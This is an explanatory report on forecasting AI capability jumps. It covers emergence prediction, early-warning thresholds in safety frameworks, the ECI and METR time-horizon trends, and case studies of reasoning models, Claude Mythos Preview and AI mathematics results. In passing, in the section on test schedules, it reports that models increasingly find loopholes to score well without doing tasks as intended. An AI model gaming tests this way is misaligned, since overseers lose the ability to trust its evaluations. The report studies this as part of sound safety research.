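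Another way is to check whether the model can follow a correct solution that it could not have written. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions and measured how well they predicted each next token. In most tests, the experts were stronger models. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has seen the steps before it. During training, these measures let the team forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. In a 90-day training run, that would be like forecasting the final score on day 5.

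### Making an ability appear early

Snell and colleagues wanted to use models that score no better than chance on a task to predict when the ability to do it would emerge. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, noted how strong a model had to be for the ability to appear each time, and extrapolated to the case with almost no examples, which is how people normally use a model.

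They described a model's score by its pre-training loss L:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. If E is 1.8, a model with a loss of 1.9 can only guess, while one with a loss of 1.7 has begun to improve. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

After estimating k, α and c from the fine-tuned models, the researchers set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

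They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public imitation of Meta's LLaMA. Using only unfinished versions of the 3-billion-weight model, they predicted where the ability would appear in the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, the margin they had set for success. They then discarded the more advanced small models to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

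| Benchmark | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of four in compute gives about 10 months of warning and a factor of two gives about 5. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.7 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a factor of four gives only about 6 months. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, would give over four years at the fivefold rate, but it covered only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

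The evidence is also limited. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger models succeeded. Larger models were already known to succeed on all four benchmarks, so the study doesn't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), but no Llama 2 model of that size exists to test the prediction.

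Someone also has to assemble examples of the task, often a few hundred, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for a long cyberattack. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

### An early sign inside the network

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear within a single training run, rather than comparing models of different sizes. The ability was induction, a simple form of copying. If a text contains the name "Anna Petrova" and "Anna" appears again later, a model with this ability will predict "Petrova" next.

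A transformer usually does this with two attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. A "previous-token head" in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Petrova" carries the information that it followed "Anna". An "induction head" in a later layer finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies that token. The second head can't work without the first, so the first may serve as an early sign.

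Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for their random starting points. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training before the ability appeared. The models crossed that threshold in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977).

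A rule based on the training loss gave just as good a correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and by then the ability was already appearing. In forecasting studies generally, a high correlation can hide that a forecast comes too late to help.

Howe then fixed the rule, with an allowance of 150 steps either way, and tried it on new kinds of runs. It passed, but further experiments showed that the 975 steps were not a constant. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the lead more than twice as long, and so did halving the number of examples per step. What stayed nearly the same was the proportion. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared after 84% of the time to emergence, which gives the rule

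time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of precursor

If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,950. Howe tested this second rule on five more runs.

| Blind test | What was new | Rule | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider network, less repetition in the text | 975 steps after the precursor, ± 150 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | A different artificial language | The same | 9 of 10 |
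| Third | A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time | 5 of 5 |

Howe also checked for false alarms by training networks that could not develop the ability. Some had only one layer, and others learned from text without repetition. None of these networks set off an alarm, and the precursor never formed in the runs without repetition.

Howe then tried to break the rule with a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. The precursor appeared in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Howe then changed the rule to sound the alarm only when the precursor was present and the model had also begun to copy slightly. This combined signal gave no false alarms in the same ten runs. In ten other runs in that language, where the ability did develop, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

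The blind tests make this unusually careful work, especially for one person with a single gaming GPU, though Howe registered the predictions in his own project rather than with a third party. The forecasts were also easier than the correlation suggests, because the 30 emergence times were close together. Guessing step 6,525 every time would have given an error of at most 875 steps. The precursor reduced that to about 150 steps.

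### Why this doesn't yet work for frontier models

Howe could watch for the previous-token head because researchers already knew how induction works. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model plans a cyberattack or designs a protein, so nobody knows which precursor to look for. An ability that no one has thought of is even harder to predict, because there is no test for it either. Howe also tried a more general signal in small networks that learn to generalise long after memorising their training data. It appeared 34,200 steps before the jump, or seemed to, but tests on fresh runs showed that it mainly reflected his own changes to the training.

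In the same experiments, an alarm that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms under normal training failed when he changed the training method. Frontier developers change their methods often. They also can't easily check an alarm the way Howe did, because they train one enormous model, whereas he trained dozens of tiny ones, including some he had deliberately prevented from learning the skill. Howe suggests building a library of these blocked runs, which may be practical for models of moderate size.

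Some evidence from larger models suggests that the precursor comes first. Howe found this order in seven sets of public models from three families, with up to about a billion weights. For example, OLMo 2 had the previous-token head but no sign of induction after 1 billion tokens of training. But each set contains only one run per configuration, so it can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

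Even if the 1.19 rule held at the frontier, the warning would be short. For an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run, the precursor would show up around day 50. Those ten or so days would be enough to pause the run or prepare extra tests, but not to develop new safeguards. The rule also may not apply to abilities that come from post-training, because Howe tested it only on pre-training.

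### From forecasts to test schedules

Since developers can't rely on forecasts alone, they also need to test models during training. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required. Companies typically make "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level on a test. In a foreword to the same report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes that risk management frameworks around the world are "still immature" and have few quantitative benchmarks.

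The forecasting research gives some idea of what the numbers might look like. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it succeeds at a dangerous task 50% of the time, and it tests the model whenever its training compute has grown fourfold. The model could pass 50% shortly after one test and keep improving until the next. So the company needs an early-warning threshold, low enough that a model just below it would still be under 50% after four times as much training. Krajewski and colleagues' formula gives this threshold if the company knows the exponent for the task. With an exponent of 0.3:

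−ln 0.50 = 0.69

0.69 × 4^0.3 = 1.05

e^(−1.05) = 0.35

The alarm should therefore go off at 35%, which leaves a safety margin of 15 points. If the company tests at every doubling of compute instead of every fourfold increase, it can set the alarm at 43%. If the ability improves faster, with an exponent of 0.5, testing at every fourfold increase requires an alarm at 25%. Forecasts also have errors, and one as large as the 5.6 points on GSM8K would be a good reason to lower the alarm from 35% to about 30%.

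A company cannot make such a calculation for an ability that is still near zero, because a score of 1% could become 50% before the next test. It can instead fine-tune the model on the task, as Snell and colleagues did, to see whether the ability is close to emerging. It can also put the safeguards in place before it has proof that they are needed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

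A testing schedule based only on training compute would miss post-training enhancements. A single enhancement could use up a fourfold margin, so a developer also has to retest finished models. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models now more often find loopholes that let them score well without doing the task as intended.

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs began, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. Its GPT-4 forecasts became public only in the report released with the model, so only OpenAI had any advance notice from them.

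## Can outside observers predict a jump from trends?

People outside the company can't fine-tune an unfinished model or search its network for precursors, so they have to work from the scores of public models. If those scores have risen steadily, an observer can draw a line through them and extend it, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but using release dates instead of training compute. Such a line has predicted general AI capability quite well since the end of 2024. An earlier line failed in autumn 2024, when developers changed how they trained their best models.

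### How well the ECI trend has predicted new models

Epoch AI fitted its current trend line for the ECI to 13 reasoning models, each of which set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 are within 2.2 points of the line, but a close fit is easier to get on models used to draw the line. A harder test is to fit a line only to the nine models released by the end of 2025 and use it to predict the four released in the next six months. The largest error is then 2.7 points, or about two and a half months of progress, so a forecast made this way in December 2025 would have been fairly accurate.

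The range of plausible scores for any one model is still wide. For a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026, Epoch AI's trend line projects a score of 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. That ten-point range equals more than eight months of progress at the current pace. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the index meant to make such uncertainty estimates more reliable.

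Records also come at irregular intervals, which makes it easy to see changes of pace that aren't there. On 31 August 2026 the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June. The trend line had reached 165, so progress seemed to be over two months behind the trend. Ten weeks later Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of it. Some of that swing may come from revisions like the one to GPT-6 Astra's score. No one could have used the index to predict which famous mathematical problems AI would solve in 2026, either.

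### METR's time horizon

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's measure, which Mozilla used to compare open and closed models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon, a term METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

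METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

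Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reported that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two horizons give a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete a 12-hour task about one time in five. Results on individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

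From 2019 to 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

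The measure is least reliable for the most capable models, because long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the best estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress even at a doubling every four months. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a possible jump, and on the same day added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

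The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks, but the phrase "are getting harder to measure" in its title suggests that the problem remains.

Even within the reliable range, equal steps on the chart don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family could therefore seem to jump in capability just by moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

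The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of growth at the recent pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

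The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. For the November update, METR added work that calls for judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An outsider who applies the headline trend to a dangerous skill has to decide whether that skill is more like programming or more like designing an evaluation.

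### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), and two indexes it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third let the computer choose whether and where to put a break. The other five curved upwards by varying degrees, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date.

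A flexible curve can usually be made to fit the past, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not seen:

1. Fit each curve to the early data only. For the ECI, this meant models up to June 2024.
2. Compare its predictions with later scores, mainly those of the next six months.
3. Add one more result, fit the curves again, and repeat to the end of the data.

It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main releases from three large companies. The conclusions stayed the same.

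On three of the measures, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the pace rose from 6 to 14 points a year. The newer line was already almost 5 points above the older one in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A single straight line gave the best predictions only on WeirdML.

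Epoch AI could not determine whether progress is now steady at a higher speed or still getting faster, because several of the upward curves predicted the three accelerating measures nearly as well. That question matters more for a forecast two years ahead than anything else in the study. Epoch AI also could not separate the possible causes, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power for each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

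A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large as the step from 150 to 160. Stretching one part of the scale could turn an accelerating curve into a straight line, which is a good reason not to take "two to three times as fast" too literally. Comparing dates avoids some of this problem. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big non-reasoning model, scored only a point more in February 2025 than the small reasoning model o1-mini had five months earlier. Reasoning models were months ahead of non-reasoning models on any scale that ranks those two as roughly equal.

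### What a forecaster would have seen in 2024

Suppose a forecaster in early September 2024 had extended the old ECI trend. The table compares that forecast with the actual scores. The fourth column gives a second forecast, made after o1 came out, which assumes that reasoning raised scores once and that progress then returned to its old pace.

| Record-setting model | Released | Old trend | Old pace, restarted from o1 | Actual score |
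|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 132.6 | – | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 134.3 | – | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 136.1 | 144.5 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136.4 | 144.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138.4 | 146.8 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 140.6 | 149.0 | 155.1 |

The first reasoning model scored 4 points above the old trend, but this was within the 90% range for a single model, which went up to about 138, so a forecaster had no strong reason to change the forecast. Three months later, o1 scored clearly above the range, but the rise might have been a one-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was almost exactly what a forecaster would expect after a one-off rise. The gap began to widen only with o3, GPT-5 and later models. The rise in level was therefore visible after three months, but the change of pace took most of a year to establish. Epoch AI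 published its full comparison of the curves four months after the last model in the table.

By the time GPT-5 appeared, the original forecast was almost 12 points too low. The old trend would not have reached GPT-5's score until around June 2027, 22 months later.

Someone forecasting at the time would probably have done worse. Epoch AI drew the old trend through ten models, five of which came out after o1-mini. The five that existed in early September 2024 had improved by only 2.3 points a year, and at that pace models would not have reached GPT-5's score until 2033. The scores are also as they stood in September 2026, so nobody had them at the time. Extending a trend works only while its causes stay the same, and there was no sign in the earlier scores that they were about to change.

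An outsider can instead try to watch the causes of a jump. When Claude Mythos appeared to be ahead of trend in spring 2026, Todd listed some signs to follow besides benchmarks. The combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Both signs are hard to fake, but they have other possible explanations. Much of the faster revenue growth came from Anthropic, which may have been taking customers from OpenAI.

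Todd was most interested in whether AI was speeding up AI research, which could change the trend again. Anthropic's researchers thought that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd thought a factor of 1.6 was more realistic, and estimated that this would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power. By November METR had investigated this inside Anthropic and, as Newsroom America reports, thought that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion, or update it themselves when the next model arrives.

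### Have forecasters been too cautious?

Besides extending trend lines, outside observers can read new papers, follow companies' plans and allow for surprises. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, and the early record supports this claim.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports an actual score of 50.3%, which Google's Minerva model achieved on the last day of that month. The forecasters had not expected such a score until 2025. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem, and used chain-of-thought prompting,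 which nobody had published when the forecasters made their predictions. Even with one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%.

The forecasters also underestimated performance on MMLU, the general knowledge test, predicting 57.1% when the actual score was 67.5%. They overestimated performance on a third benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They predicted 70.4%, but the best system reached 66.6%.

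In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts to forecast AI and other risks. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely to happen by 2025, with the superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%.

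Forecasts made in 2025 often erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. In April, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress keeps accelerating. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score that month was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. AI had therefore made about half the expected gain. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 still managed only about one hour in February 2026.

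*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. In mid-January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. The old seven-month doubling time suggested a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the estimate in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

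If Astra's working week means about 40 hours, the January forecast was low, since 40 was the top of its middle range. But the March revision may turn out too high, because one more doubling between September and the end of the year would bring the horizon to only about 80 hours. METR also changed its tasks in the meantime, so nobody can score either forecast precisely.

A forecast can also predict a benchmark result correctly but misjudge what it means in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own research. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do,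 which seems right for messy research work. The trends may still be accurate for tasks with a clear test of success, which include many cyberattacks.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2021 and 2022 most expected too little progress, especially in mathematics, where new methods soon raised scores far above the old trend. In 2025 some forecasters who had built acceleration into their predictions expected too much. These few well-known cases are not a random sample, so it makes more sense to widen the range of new forecasts than to raise them all by a fixed amount. The two errors also have different consequences, since someone who prepares too early for a dangerous capability loses money, while someone who prepares too late may have no defence.

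### How often other technologies have jumped

AI has too short a history to show how often large jumps occur, so the research group AI Impacts looked at other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each sudden advance by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large. A jump is "robust" if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

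Altitude records show how this works. According to AI Impacts (2015), a balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 was worth 1,032 years of earlier progress, because people had found hardly any way to send things higher before. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells to 42,300 metres in 1918, worth 227 years. In 1944 a V-2 rocket beat the V-2 record of two years before by almost 90,000 metres. This gain was far bigger in metres than the other two but was worth only 11 years, because the record was already rising quickly.

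In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. The 88 jumps it found came from 63 events, because one invention can affect several measures. Only 15 of those events produced robust jumps. Ten produced robust jumps of over a century, and the other five produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years.

The figure of 20 out of 38 is a poor estimate of the chance that AI will jump. AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions, many of them from people answering a Facebook or Quora question about technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Ordinary technologies that improved steadily had little chance of being included, so the true proportion is probably lower. Gaps in the records can also create false jumps. Two improvements in cotton processing, in 1747 and 1788, each looked like more than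 a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts thought ignorance of earlier progress could easily explain this. Some of the trends also cover centuries, and one jump in 200 years implies a much lower annual risk than one jump in five years.

The study also used a much coarser scale than most people preparing for AI need. At the ECI's old pace of 6 points a year, a moderate jump would have required a score above 190 in September 2024, well above the score of any model released since. The actual rise was equal to about nine months of progress and would not have counted as a jump at all. Yet defenders can usually expect less than nine months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

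## How much warning did recent jumps give, and to whom?

Reasoning models raised capability by about as much as nine months of normal progress. The first press report on the project behind them appeared almost ten months before the release, which was in principle enough time to prepare. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use that time, because the report did not indicate how large the gain would be or when it would arrive. Before Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the mathematical proofs of that autumn, outsiders again had to rely on leaks, rumours and partial results, while company staff were already working with the models.

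### Reasoning models

Some of the groundwork was public. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on training a second model to check each step of a mathematical solution. In July Noam Brown, known for programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, joined the company and wrote on social media that he wanted to generalize the planning methods behind such programs. An attentive reader could have guessed OpenAI's direction from this, but not whether it would succeed.

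On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a possible breakthrough, and that some staff saw promise in a project called Q*. Its sources said the model could solve math problems at a grade-school level, which Reuters could not verify. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "unfortunate leak" in an interview with The Verge and declined to say more. So people inside the company knew of the project at least 295 days before o1 came out.

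Taken literally, the claim was unimpressive, because GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting already solved 92% of the word problems in GSM8K. The staff were excited about what the early results implied for later versions, but outsiders had no way to check those implications.

The next reports were more specific. In July 2024 Reuters described an internal project called Strawberry, which aimed to improve models' reasoning through a special kind of post-training. In late August The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to American national security officials and hoped to release it in the autumn. That warning was usable but came only about two weeks before the release on 12 September.

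Rivals could then aim to match o1's results. On 20 November, 69 days after o1 was announced, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model on its website and reported a higher AIME score than o1-preview's. It released the full model, R1, with open weights 130 days after the o1 announcement.

OpenAI's researchers could also preview future capabilities. Noam Brown explained in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) that reasoning models do better on almost any reasoning test the longer they think. A developer can therefore use a huge amount of computing power on a few questions to get a rough preview of what an ordinary user will be able to do in a few years. Before o1's release, only people with access to the model could try this. Since then, anyone with enough money has been able to do it with a public model, but never with the newest one.

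### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos Preview at least 42 days before it was announced, and the public had 12 days' warning. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the system card, the technical report that came with the model. On 26 March, Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. The draft described the model as far ahead of all others in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners. Fable 5, the public counterpart, followed on 9 June.

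On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

Many people had seen no such difference between the two models, partly because some of the first tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved during training) that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The partners received a later checkpoint, the "April" version. The difference became clear when Britain's AISI tested that version, which completed Cooling Tower, the harder of AISI's two simulated networks, in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. Further training between the two checkpoints is the obvious explanation.

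The benchmarks themselves hid some of the gap, because both models were close to the highest possible score. The formula behind the ECI shows how this happens. Suppose one model is 5 points more capable than another, and a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. If the benchmark's difficulty is 15 points below the weaker model's capability, the expected scores are

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × 15)) = 95% and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × 20)) = 98%

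A difference of three points is easy to dismiss as noise. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities, they would be expected to score 38% and 62%. Harder benchmarks of this kind, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out later and contributed much of the lead that Epoch AI measured.

A test can also stop measuring progress well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. This problem is central to the dispute over Mythos. An analysis from early May, *How good is Mythos?*, treats a benchmark called CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend. Epoch AI suspects CyberGym could no longer distinguish between the best models, because about 5% of its task descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear which results count.

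### The evidence against a large jump

*How good is Mythos?* pooled the cybersecurity tests available in early May and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Its 90th-percentile estimate for Mythos was 2.6 months, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two analyses used different tests, and *How good is Mythos?* came too early to include AISI's results for the April version.

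The earlier analysis is right that counting only complete successes made Mythos Preview's advance on AISI's other simulated network look more abrupt than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this 32-step network, in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic emphasised this. But Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older, had already completed 28 of the steps in its best attempt. GPT-5.5 then completed the whole network in two of ten attempts, and each token it produced cost four to five times less.

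The seven-month estimate also applies mainly to one skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack, which most of Epoch AI's benchmarks measure. Epoch AI treats finding flaws as a separate skill, for which it had to rely on less direct evidence. Twenty-one large organisations, including partners that had used Mythos Preview, recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. This apparent jump may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic had also promised its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a budget that size.

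Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this more cautious reading. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools, though curl may have few flaws left to find because so many people and tools have checked it. The start-up AISLE also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

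So the model was probably a large advance in building attacks and a smaller one in finding flaws. The advance in building attacks matters to defenders because they often leave known flaws unrepaired for weeks, assuming that few attackers have the skill to use them.

### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

The same model also looked like a jump in general capability, but only compared with Anthropic's other models. On the company's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score on Epoch AI's index, which covers all developers, and found a lead of only one month (the range was from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead).

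The investor and writer Ramez Naam concluded from a similar conversion that Anthropic had caught up, since its models had consistently scored below OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant anything. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepted the conversion but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that Claude models have particular weaknesses that lower their ECI scores, and that Mythos presumably shares them. If a Claude model stops trailing despite these weaknesses, forecasters should expect more from the next one. He attributed the gain to Anthropic learning to train a larger model usefully.

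Much of this depends on the date used. Analysts plot most models on the day the public can first use them, but they plotted Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, 7 April. Fable 5 came out 63 days later. The frontier gains about 2.4 points in that time, so a score that was one month ahead of the trend on 7 April was one month behind it when Fable 5 came out.

It's still unclear from later models whether the gain was a one-off. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the company's old trend, so the improvement had not carried over to its ordinary models. The ECI record then didn't rise from June to the end of August, which suggests a one-off gain, but by November it was well above the trend again. Anthropic says that human researchers made the advance without significant help from AI. It also says it can't publish the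 details because they would be useful to competitors, so outsiders can't tell whether the same method will work again.

People also disagreed about whether anyone should have been surprised. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that scores on one hacking benchmark had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Any steady trend can look sudden if one counts only the tasks above a certain difficulty. Mowshowitz replied that sometimes those are the tasks that matter. He and some others had expected such a model fairly soon, but the vast majority had not expected one at all. Its timing seems to have surprised even Anthropic.

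### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the signs were public for more than a year. After AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, companies turned to the open problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. *mathematicians future* (2025) gives a sceptical account of the publicity. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just used GPT-5 in a proof. Aaronson found that it could help an expert who was stuck, but thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper.

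By May 2026 an AI model had solved Erdős's unit distance problem, which Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, calls one of the central open problems of its field. Around the end of July, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten more problems, including several in theoretical computer science. Yuen (2026), who had worked on one of the ten for a couple of years as a graduate student, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that this batch "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not".

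On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The solution took 10,000 copies of an unreleased model 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, according to Patel, who estimates that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce that many tokens.

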